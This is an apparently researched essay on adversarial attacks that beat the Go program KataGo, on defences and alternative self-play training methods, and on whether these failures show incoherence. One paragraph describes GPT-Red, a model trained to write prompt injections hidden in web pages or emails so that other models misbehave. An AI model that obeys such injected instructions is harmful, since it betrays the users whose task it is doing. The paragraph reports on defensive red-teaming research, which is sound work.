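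The adversary's method relies on bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. The connection is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two points between the pairs, the owner can play on the other. In one game, the first joint appeared at move 24, and a large ring containing several joints had formed by move 102. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding it. From move 217 it threatened to split the joints, and KataGo connected them at moves 218 and 220. Each connection used up one of the ring's own liberties. KataGo made its fatal mistake at move 222, and the adversary captured the ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones that the adversary had left with a single liberty.

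The other new attacker was trained from the finished cyclic adversary, which is public. It passes for its first several moves, for reasons the researchers could not determine, and then builds a fairly conventional ring. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Both attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo's 512, so they might have won by searching more. To check, the researchers reduced the attackers' search and kept KataGo's the same. These two attackers and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of their games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search, so they do not depend on searching more than KataGo.

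The results at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that hardening KataGo increased the compute needed to attack it. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, their original adversary won 94% of its games at that setting after about 1,200 V100 days, while the bamboo-joint attacker won 4% against the hardened network after about 1,400. With little search, though, the hardened network took less compute to beat than the original had. At 256 visits, the attacker won over 60% of its games after 500 V100 days.

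It is hard to predict what more training would have achieved. The bamboo-joint attacker had stopped improving, but the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high search. The ninth adversary's wins at 65,536 visits show that a weakness exists for an attacker to find.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu's local-rule hypothesis suggested a different kind of defence, changing the network's architecture. According to *Vision transformer*, another of the project's pages, the programs known to lose to cyclic attacks all use convolutional networks. If the convolutional design causes the weakness, a different architecture might remove it without special training.

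Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, an image-recognition architecture that divides its input into small patches, in this case two points by two. The network has the same inputs and output layers as KataGo's. They trained it purely by self-play, first with 4 layers, then 8 and finally 16, using 563 V100 GPU-days in total.

The transformer was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but with 65,536 visits its estimated rating was 3,974, slightly above the highest rating any human has reached. A faster and slightly weaker setup climbed to ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem, which its developers fixed by adding custom starting positions to its training. The transformer's training did not include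 these positions.

With no further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more V100 days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its total training used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, but this ratio is a poor measure of robustness because the transformer's training was so short. Even the added training, however, used 73% as much compute as training the transformer, a far higher proportion than for any KataGo network.

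As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in nearly the same way as the transformer. The attacker that had learned to beat the transformer also beat this network, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. They also tested both programs at several stages of training. The programs became vulnerable to rings early, and this vulnerability did not decline. As they became stronger against ordinary opponents, they became more vulnerable to the original adversary. At equal strength, the transformer was perhaps slightly less vulnerable.

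The transformer's misjudgement was also specific to closed rings. In one 11 × 11 position that Black should win, it estimated White's chance of winning at 80% on average with 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the closed ring correctly, estimating White's chance at 6.5%.

This shows that the weakness does not require a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is self-play, which seldom produces large rings. But both designs learned by self-play, so the experiment does not test that explanation directly. The fault could also lie in how neural networks generalise from rare examples, whatever produces them. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, but they doubt that a few more layers would help, because the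 program is already vulnerable on 13 × 13 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Its designers report that this reduced the cyclic adversary's success from 70% to 24%. The error in recognising rings fell by more than half, and accuracy on ladders rose from 59% to 80%. However, these tests used an existing adversary, and both training defences easily passed that kind of test but then failed against an attacker trained to beat them.

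### A few faults or an endless supply?

Before any of these results, the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new adversary, no matter how many the developers fixed.

None of the three defences met the human standard. In the ring attacks on each of them, a person could save the game by capturing the group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot escape. Against the gift attack, a person would not offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues estimate that amateurs can find the right defence almost every time.

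With more search, the hardened networks recovered quickly against the gift and bamboo-joint attackers. Against the strongest ring attackers, however, they needed a larger increase in search than they did to overcome a limited copy of themselves.

The amounts of compute used can support either possibility. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Without the ninth adversary, which KataGo was not trained against, the ratio is still about 15. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

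But a developer who uses this method has to train both the adversaries and the defender. The adversaries took a lot of compute because each had to discover a new attack, and each round of defence training had to wait until it did. An outside attacker needs to succeed only once. The last stage of training the ninth adversary took more than three times as much compute as all nine rounds of defence training, but less than a quarter of what the developers had used for the eight earlier adversaries and the defence together.

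Whether the method would ever finish depends on whether attacks become harder to find, and there are some signs that they do. The first two adversaries trained until KataGo was using 1,024 visits, which took 238 and 439 V100 days, while the fifth reached only 32 visits after 862 days. The ninth then reached 512 visits in 1,005 days. The researchers changed their settings and their reasons for stopping between runs, so these figures don't show a clean trend. Tseng and colleagues also think the adversaries that did poorly had probably got stuck on mediocre attacks, since the ninth adversary beat the versions of KataGo that had seemed to resist them.

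Wu's explanation in a March 2026 interview with Go Magic supports the pessimistic view. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. Even ordinary races to capture can take a huge number of forms, because the groups can have different numbers of liberties, share some of them, have large or small eyes, or depend on a ko, and a race may involve three or four groups. Adding a ring multiplies the possibilities again. Hand-written examples can cover most of them, but KataGo will still misjudge some large rings with unusual combinations of features.

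He gives an example of a rule of thumb that fails on rings. If one player's stones surround a point and the opponent controls at least two of its four diagonal neighbours, the point is usually a false eye, which the opponent can eventually destroy. But when a group loops back on itself, two such eyes can keep it alive, in a shape called the two-headed dragon. This often puzzles people at first, but they understand it after an explanation or a few examples. KataGo seems to need many examples of each variation.

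This approach works better for the flying dagger opening, which is difficult but always begins from the same few stones in a corner, so a developer can collect the important positions. This is harder for ring attacks because the attacker can choose the ring's size, its place on the board and what goes inside it.

The evidence so far fits a middle position. Most of the successful attacks belong to one family, which suggests that KataGo's weaknesses are not just unrelated bugs, and training has made the remaining weaknesses harder to exploit when the program searches deeply. But the family is very large, and these experiments don't show that repairs will eventually cover all of it. The gift attack also exploits a weakness that doesn't involve rings.

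Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them, or training with a more varied population of opponents. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is under attack. Every attacker here could practise against an opponent that never changed, and continued learning would remove that advantage.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

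KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. In May 2024 its developers began releasing larger and stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because doing so would have required substantial changes to their software. The public training run was still going in May 2026, when the developers used the release notes for version 1.16.5 to invite volunteers to donate computing power.

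KataGo adopted transformers in the summer of 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei's announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports much stronger play at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but does not mention rings. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness, but their transformer was much weaker than KataGo and had no training on ring positions.

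There appears to be no published attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024. The best available evidence on the newer networks is Wu's statement that they now judge most ring positions correctly. However, his statement concerns known types of position, and a new adversary beat the May 2024 network even though it also handled those well. Shin Jinseo's match doesn't show whether the current networks are harder to exploit, because he avoided fights and did not try to build a ring. To find out, someone would have to train a new adversary against one of them and compare the compute required with the 293 V100 days that were enough in 2024.

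## Training methods meant to lower exploitability

Tseng and colleagues' comparison of network designs did not show whether self-play causes KataGo's trouble with large rings. Testing this requires changing the training method while keeping the game, the network and the amount of training the same. Researchers have made such comparisons in smaller games. The alternatives to plain self-play either train best responses deliberately or stop the policy from changing too abruptly.

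### Adding best responses to a population

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that builds up a population of policies by repeatedly training a new one to beat those already there:

1. The policies in the population play one another, and the program records the average results in a table.
2. The program treats the table as a small game in which a move consists of choosing a policy from the population. It computes a Nash equilibrium of this small game, such as using one policy in 40% of games and another in 60%.
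3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against this fixed mixture, much as Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a fixed KataGo.
4. The new policy joins the population, and the next round begins.

Suppose the population for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock. The best response is paper. In the small game between rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. Once the population contains all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can do better than tie with it on average. Two self-play copies that had only encountered rock and paper would keep tying with paper. PSRO avoids this because in the third step the learner looks for a winning reply in the whole game, though it still has to try scissors occasionally.

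If every best response is exact, the exploitability of the mixture eventually goes to zero, but getting there can take a great deal of compute. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that each round means solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the number of policies needed may grow exponentially with the number of situations in the game. In Go, training the cyclic adversary took 10–14% of the compute used to train KataGo, so seven to ten rounds of that size would take as much compute as training KataGo itself.

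### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a related method called league training, in which all the players learn at the same time instead of one after another. The main agents, which the developers intend to use, train against themselves and saved copies of other players in the league, and they play more games against opponents that beat them. Main exploiters train only against the main agents and so learn to target their weaknesses, while league exploiters look for strategies that beat the league as a whole. Exploiters restart from time to time, which encourages them to find new weaknesses instead of refining an old one.

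Like the adversary that beat KataGo, a main exploiter is trained to find a victim's weaknesses, but its victim keeps learning. The pass attack took only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, so an exploiter in a Go league would probably have found it early. The cyclic attack needed 4.7% to win most of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. An exploiter that restarted too often would never train long enough to reach that win rate.

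AlphaStar's success does not show how much the league contributed, because its training also used games by human experts.

### Regularised self-play and DeepNash

Regularisation changes the learning rule and needs no population. Rudolph and colleagues describe a method called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Bigr]$$

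Here *q*(*a*) is the value of move *a*, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours high-value moves. The second penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, with strength α, and the third limits how much the policy can change in one update, with step size *s*. If ρ plays every move equally often, the second term rewards the policy for staying random.

A fixed reference has a drawback, because the policy settles at a compromise between the equilibrium and ρ. Perolat and colleagues avoid this in DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, by replacing the reference repeatedly:

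1. They change the rewards so that a player who chooses a move more often than the reference does pays a penalty to the opponent. For a player with policy π choosing move *a*, the penalty is α log(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)).
2. The program trains by self-play on the changed game until its policy settles.
3. The settled policy becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

They illustrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and player 1 wins if the coins match. Both reference policies start by showing heads 99.9% of the time, and α is 0.2. After the first round, player 1 shows heads 90% of the time and player 2 shows it 26% of the time. Continuing the calculation gives 47% and 39% after the second round, then 48% and 50% after the third. The equilibrium is 50% each. Unlike fictitious play or CFR, this method brings the current policy to equilibrium, so it doesn't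 need to store or average old policies.

DeepNash plays Stratego, whose game tree is about 10^175 times larger than that of Go. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents that try to exploit it, but their evidence is these results and a convergence proof for its training method. They say estimating a best response during training is intractable in Stratego. DeepNash also had help that the proof does not cover, since it filters out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes during play, and a former world champion looked for weaknesses in successive versions so that the developers could correct them.

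### Exact exploitability in five games

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had dismissed ordinary self-play too quickly, since earlier comparisons had mostly relied on tiny games or match results. Rudolph's team wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets. The games were Liar's Dice, which is a bluffing game, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on 3 × 3 boards in which players cannot see each other's moves.

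The comparison covered seven algorithms. Three of them, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, were generic policy-gradient methods, which play games and make moves that led to good results more likely. The other four were PSRO, NFSP (a neural version of fictitious play), ESCHER (a neural version of CFR) and R-NaD (the algorithm behind DeepNash).

For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, for 5,250 runs in total. They then ran the five best combinations again with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted ten million steps and used a network of the same size.

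The generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. The table shows PSRO's results for its 50 combinations of settings in four of the games. An exploitability of 1 means a best response wins every game.

| Game | Information sets (millions) | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting |
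|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 0.72 or less | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.75 or less | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.79 or less | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.80 or less | 0.99 |

By comparison, magnetic mirror descent reached roughly 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, by an approximate measure. PSRO found an equilibrium in Dark Hex only with some settings and seeds.

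All three successful methods regularise training by rewarding randomness, so these results do not show that self-play without this reward is hard to exploit. The strength of the reward had a large effect on exploitability. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Ordinary self-play may therefore have failed in earlier studies because they used too little regularisation.

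When Rudolph and colleagues ran CFR exactly, with a separate entry for every information set and no neural network, exploitability fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 in the three harder board games after 512 rounds. An improved version reached about 0.001 or less. CFR lost its advantage only in the neural version, which has to estimate regrets from sampled games, so the results do not show that CFR itself is a poor method.

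Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version each of PSRO, neural fictitious play and neural CFR, and that longer training or different settings might change the ranking. A more serious limitation for Go is that these benchmarks present little or no exploration difficulty, as Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. On a 3 × 3 board, a player who sometimes moves at random will soon find most winning replies. The cyclic attack takes more than 100 well-chosen moves, so a reward for randomness would probably not be enough to find it.

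Lanier and colleagues address exploration by starting some training games from positions in recorded play, much as KataGo's developers do with custom starting positions. They propose using recordings of skilled humans, but so far they have tested the method only with synthetic data, where it lowered exploitability for the same amount of computation. In games with hidden information, the method can distort the equilibrium, because a different starting point changes what players should believe about each other's cards. They reduce this problem by including the type of start in the network's input. Go avoids the problem because it has no hidden information, but human games would have been a poor source of starting positions for training against the ring attack, since people rarely play in the way it requires.

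### A better estimate of each move's advantage

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) improved the generic methods further. These methods adjust each move's probability according to its advantage, which is how much better the expected result is after that move than on average in the same position. The usual estimate of advantage adds up the changes in value over the rest of the game, so it also includes luck from later moves. This noise fades in most single-player tasks as the policy settles on its preferred moves, but it remains in games with hidden information, where a good policy keeps randomizing its moves.

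In matching pennies, suppose player 1 shows heads and player 2, choosing second without seeing the coin, picks a side at random. Showing heads has an advantage of 0 for player 1, but the usual estimate is +1 or −1, depending on what player 2 happens to choose. For each later move, the usual method adds

$$\delta=r+V(\text{next position})-V(\text{current position})$$

where *r* is the reward and *V* the expected result. Fan and Farina instead add

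$$\delta^{+}=r+V(\text{next position})-Q(\text{current position},\text{move})$$

where *Q* is the expected result once the player has chosen that move. If player 2 shows tails, the reward is −1 and the game is over. The old term is −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, and the new one is −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0, which removes the noise. This works perfectly only if *Q* is exact. With a learned estimate, errors in *Q* take the place of some of the noise.

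In Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, this change lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with four tuned policy-gradient methods, and used about 5% more computation. The results of those four methods were already better than those in Rudolph and colleagues' study.

Fan and Farina also trained programs for two much larger games, but judged them by matches against other programs. One beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game. The other won 33 ± 19 mbb/g against Slumbot over a million hands of no-limit hold'em, without any search during play. That win is impressive for a program trained in 63 hours on four consumer graphics cards, but it does not show whether the reductions in exploitability carried over to the larger game. LBR would be a natural next test, since the program's network gives its action probabilities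 for any hand.

### Tests with trained attackers

Some studies have compared training methods by attacking the finished policies, as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained a player against a population of opponents in two small games, Laser Tag and Simple Push, and then trained new adversaries to beat it. The adversaries needed more training to beat this player than to beat one trained by ordinary self-play, so the larger population gave some protection. However, training with *n* opponents took *n* + 1 times as much compute, and in Simple Push, using more than two opponents brought no significant gain.

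Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, used a more complex game, the fighting game Street Fighter II, with programs that see only the screen images. Their software includes PSRO and a league in which each side has a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. They trained a program that consistently beat all 12 of the game's built-in characters, but found it difficult to train one that a dedicated opponent could not exploit. AlphaStar's developers had human games to draw on, but Li, Ding and colleagues conclude that without human knowledge or demonstrations, existing methods remain limited in games like Street Fighter II.

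*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with plain self-play. It gives the same basic learner a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is either fixed, periodically replaced by a snapshot (as in R-NaD), or computed as a moving average of the learner's recent policies. After training, Savcı froze each policy and trained a new attacker against it. The table shows how often the attacker won in four board games, averaged over eight runs.

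| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference | Regular snapshots | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi (3 × 4 board) | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex (11 × 11 board) | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Regularising towards a reference that changes over time made the policy much harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, but every form of regularisation made it easier to exploit in Animal Shogi. Savcı attributes the difference to whether plain self-play converges. The attacker's win rate against plain self-play fell steadily during training in Animal Shogi, from 52% to 35% and then 28%, but hardly fell in Connect Four and Othello. Regularisation only hindered self-play where it was already converging, and in Animal Shogi the unregularised policy also beat the regularised ones in direct matches.

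This explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but it rests on a single case, because Animal Shogi is the only game in which plain self-play converged. Plain self-play made no progress in Hex, yet regularisation barely helped there, so Hex fits the explanation only with an extra condition. Savcı interprets the result as a sign that the game was too hard for this learner, which had no search. The attackers also had a limited training budget, so their 43% win rate in Connect Four does not rule out that a stronger attacker would win more often than it lost.

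The fixed reference did poorly here, although magnetic mirror descent, which uses one, was among the best methods in Rudolph and colleagues' games. One likely reason is that a fixed pull towards random play helps a player that has to hide information but makes it lose games when the whole board is visible. Lanier and colleagues report that other researchers also found lower exploitability with a moving-average reference than with a uniform one in several benchmark games.

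A changing reference can lag too far behind the policy and pull it back towards an older, more exploitable version. In another of Savcı's test games, this ruined none of 40 runs when the program took a snapshot every 100 updates, a quarter when it took one every 200, and more than half when it took one every 800. The moving average failed in the same way when it changed too slowly. A developer might not notice such a failure without training an attacker.

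Outside games, OpenAI has trained a dedicated attacker at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that learns to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page or an email to make another model misbehave. It trains alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack, and a defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. Defenders trained against an attacker that was still learning resisted unfamiliar attacks better than defenders trained against frozen attackers. OpenAI's production model, trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted most attacks of kinds left out of its training, but some still succeeded. Wallace and colleagues say robustness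 is far from solved. These results support the idea behind AlphaStar's exploiters, though the tests don't show how well a new attacker trained specifically against the finished model would do.

### Which methods have faced an attacker in a large game

The hardest exploitability test of each method has usually come in a much smaller game than the one that made the method famous.

| Training method | Hardest test against a best response or trained attacker | Largest game with match results only |
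|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style self-play with search | Go | – |
| The same, with added training on attacks | Go | – |
| Regularised self-play | 11 × 11 Hex, without search | Stratego |
| PSRO | Street Fighter II | Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of Stratego |
| League with exploiters | Street Fighter II | StarCraft II |

Only AlphaZero-style programs, including the hardened versions of KataGo, appear to have been tested against a trained attacker in a game as large as Go, and the attackers beat them. No such test seems to have been published for AlphaStar, DeepNash or the newer Stratego program Ataraxos. They may look less exploitable than KataGo only because nobody has attacked them as thoroughly.

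In the smaller comparisons, changing the training method made policies much harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, which is some evidence that plain self-play is at fault. But it is still unclear which method would work in Go, because the best one varied from game to game and none of these comparisons included a program that searches before each move. Lanier and colleagues consider it currently computationally infeasible to find even approximate equilibria in games as large as StarCraft.

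A direct test would be to train two Go programs to the same strength, one by plain self-play and one with a league or a moving reference, and then give the same attacker equal compute against each. This would take a great deal of compute at KataGo's scale. A 13 × 13 board would need less and would still be large enough, since the cyclic attack works on boards of 12 × 12 and above.

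## Are these failures of coherence?

Losing to an adversary does not by itself show that a program is incoherent. But the attacks on KataGo are an unusually direct test of a well-known argument that competition removes incoherence.

### From exploitation to coherence

Applied to self-play, the argument runs as follows:

1. An opponent can profit from an agent's incoherent choices.
2. Adversarial training, including self-play, supplies opponents who do this.
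3. Training removes behaviour that loses.
4. A strong agent trained this way is therefore coherent, at least wherever an opponent could profit from incoherence.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues for the first premise. In one of its examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so if she values apples at all, she would have done better not to trade. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that some alternative is better in one respect and worse in none.

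Omohundro's slides *Coopetition in Biology, Economics and AI* (2009) add that competition "pushes systems toward economic rationality". *Optimized agent appears coherent* extends the idea to machine learning. Its example is a traveller with circular preferences between three cities, who spends $150 on taxis and ends up back at the start. A reinforcement learner that stops making the round trip keeps the $150, so training favours the change even if nobody recognises the trip as irrational. The argument applies only if the optimisation is strong and general enough and the better behaviour is reasonably easy to compute.

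Wang and colleagues had a similar expectation of self-play in Go, which is partly why they considered KataGo a hard target.

*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. The most cited theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, does not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, since they show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets certain to lose money, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences.

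Thornley's main example is an agent with gaps in its preferences. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to either. Such an agent does not maximise expected utility, but it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, is more sympathetic. She describes three ways pressure towards coherence could act: agents may reform themselves, the process that creates them may select for coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Only the last two apply to KataGo, which cannot revise its own network. Grace also stresses that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it, and an incentive to change does not guarantee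 change. *AI prediction case study 5* similarly objects to Omohundro that being exploitable does not by itself drive an AI to become rational.

### Where the argument breaks

The first premise holds for some incoherences but not all. Leela Chess Zero sometimes gives a board and its rotated copy clearly different values, but nobody has shown how to win games by exploiting this difference. *Optimized agent appears coherent* makes an exception for harmless inconsistencies, so the example is more a correction to the premise than a refutation of it.

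The third premise is fairly well supported. In iterated adversarial training, KataGo quickly learned to beat each new adversary. But the conclusion holds only if training also removes the fault that caused the losses, and the next adversary still won by using a different kind of ring.

The argument's most serious problem is that its second premise fails for plain self-play. Because of the coverage gap, the opponent has the same blind spot as the program and rarely exploits it.

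Few of KataGo's training games are likely to have corrected this mistake. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, which would be fewer than 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million training games. If the opposing copy exploited the mistake one time in a hundred, fewer than 570 games would have helped correct it, and most of the others would have reinforced it.

The adversary has the same problem. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player observes that the adversary often reaches a winning position and then gives the win away several times before it captures the ring. KataGo rarely takes advantage of these mistakes, so the adversary never learns to avoid them. People who use the attack almost always close off every way for KataGo to recover once they are winning. Training against one fixed opponent therefore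 does not correct faults that the opponent fails to exploit.

By contrast, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em had almost no exploitable weakness, because its training covered every decision in the game. Competition seems to remove exploitable faults only to the extent that it reaches the situations where they matter. There is a hint of this in Omohundro's slides, which list three ingredients of approximately rational behaviour: a source of diversity, a selection mechanism and an updating mechanism. Self-play provides strong selection and updating, but its diversity comes mostly from random variation in one network's moves.

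*Optimized agent appears coherent* allows for such a case, conceding that a training pressure might be strong enough to produce a highly capable agent and still be certain to leave some particular incoherence uncorrected. It adds that the agent's own optimisation would also have to leave the fault in place, or the agent would modify itself to remove it. A defender could therefore reply that KataGo falls outside the argument because it cannot modify itself. That reply is fair, but it weakens the argument, since superhuman strength gained through competition would no longer be enough to infer coherence.

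The Go results also bear on a weaker claim, that people won't be able to see whatever incoherence remains in a very capable system. Yudkowsky suggests that if such a system goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, human observers won't notice either. This was partly true of KataGo, whose weakness with rings went unnoticed through years of public play. But once the adversary had exposed the weakness, an amateur could predict where KataGo would go wrong and plan a whole game around it.

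Before the Go attacks, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposed that very successful agents can have stable weaknesses that seldom or never cause failures in normal use. KataGo's trouble with rings fits most of that description, since it arose in training, persisted for years, and hardly affects ordinary games. However, Casper was writing about flawed principles of decision-making, while KataGo's fault seems to lie in how it evaluates a shape on the board.

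### Three readings of a lost ring

One reading is that KataGo's judgements contradict one another, because it gives opposite evaluations of two positions that a Go player would see as essentially the same problem. It misjudges a closed ring but not a nearly identical broken one. In comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu adds that this holds even if the group inside stays trapped, and whether most of the ring's liberties are on the outside or shared with the inner group.

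This is still weaker evidence of contradiction than a rotated chessboard, because the rules of Go don't guarantee that a broken ring is worth as much as a closed one. Someone has to analyse both positions to find out whether they are equal in value.

The collapse of KataGo's winning estimates looks more like a contradiction, but some of it comes from the search looking further ahead. *Optimized agent appears coherent* describes a similar case. An agent may give a theorem a lower probability when asked about it alone than when asked about it together with a helpful lemma, because the lemma suggests a proof. These answers conflict, since two statements together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. But the agent never held both views at once, because the second question helped it think.

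A good test would be to take the adversary's games, have KataGo evaluate the position before and after each move it recommends, using the same amount of search, and count the large changes in its evaluation. If large changes were much more common than in equally complicated ordinary games, and remained so with more search, that would be evidence of incoherence.

Another reading is that KataGo acts consistently on a false belief that the ring is safe. It ignores the stones closing in on the ring and takes points elsewhere, which would make sense if the ring were safe. Thornley allows for such cases in discussing money-pump arguments, since an agent can make a dominated choice because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, even if its preferences have no defect.

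Wu's local-rule hypothesis suggests what the false belief might be. A network that counted the same points repeatedly around a ring would overrate large rings, but it would apply the same method everywhere. Wu adds that training may favor this method because recording which points have already been visited takes more memory.

KataGo's value network learns to predict the results of self-play. Its estimates might be accurate forecasts of self-play for some ring positions, since a copy of KataGo might well fail to capture the ring. But they must often have been wrong even as forecasts of self-play. Wu saw them change dramatically within two months of adding ring positions to the start of some self-play games, and KataGo played both sides of those games.

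It is hard to call this a false belief, because everything KataGo needs to know is on the board. Thornley discusses the Complete Class Theorem, which applies to agents with complete and transitive preferences. By this theorem, a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility under some beliefs that give every possible set of circumstances a positive probability.

In Go, the opponent's entire strategy can count as the circumstances. A program that copied KataGo until its last chance to save the ring, then played perfectly, would do at least as well as KataGo against every opponent and better against the adversary. KataGo's policy is therefore dominated, and no beliefs of that kind could justify it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is not dominated, because nothing does better against scissors.

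But every champion who has blundered in a winning position also fails this test. Perfect coherence would require perfect play, so it makes more sense to ask how coherent a program is given how much computing it can do. By that standard, I think the false-belief reading fits the 2022 network better, because its errors follow a simple pattern. It overrates closed rings but evaluates broken ones correctly.

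The hardened networks fit the idea of a consistent false belief less well. They defend against some rings and not others, although Tseng and colleagues find that people see little difference between the rings. That looks more like a set of partial corrections than one wrong rule. A simple rule that could predict in advance which rings a network will misjudge would be evidence for a consistent false belief.

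The remaining explanation is about why the fault survived, so it is compatible with either of the others. Self-play may remove only the mistakes that its opponents can find and punish with a given amount of effort. If so, the remaining faults should be in situations that rarely decide ordinary games. Large rings and the repetition rule behind the gift attack both fit this description.

If this explanation is stated loosely, it fits any result, because a failed attack can always mean that the fault was too hard to find. It becomes testable if someone specifies in advance how much effort finding a fault should take. It would gain support if each round of hardening increased the effort needed to find the next attack, and so far the evidence on this is mixed. It would lose support if a fault survived training even though it often lost games there and was easy to punish. KataGo's habit of passing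 too early is probably not such a fault, because KataGo searches during self-play, which nearly removes the habit, so few training games would have been lost to it.

### Would a frozen human do better?

KataGo could not learn during the attack, and few people would do well under the same conditions. A human champion would have to forget each game as soon as it ended and face an attacker who could find out what the champion would play in any position. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, which would take a person about 274 years at ten games a day.

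A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* raises this objection by imagining a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If someone trained a winning strategy by querying the simulator millions of times, the commenter thinks it would be borderline to say that they had beaten Carlsen. Casper also notes that humans can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. It would be surprising if a champion who could not learn from past games had no exploitable habits.

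Another participant replies that exploiting any flaw in Carlsen's play would probably take a top grandmaster, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo is a weak player. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has trained an adversary against a human whose play stays fixed. The cyclic attack fails against people, but that adversary was trained to beat KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues' standard of human robustness avoids some of this difficulty because it does not require a program to be unexploitable or assume that people are. KataGo fails this standard against ring attacks, so it has a weakness that people do not share, though they may have others.

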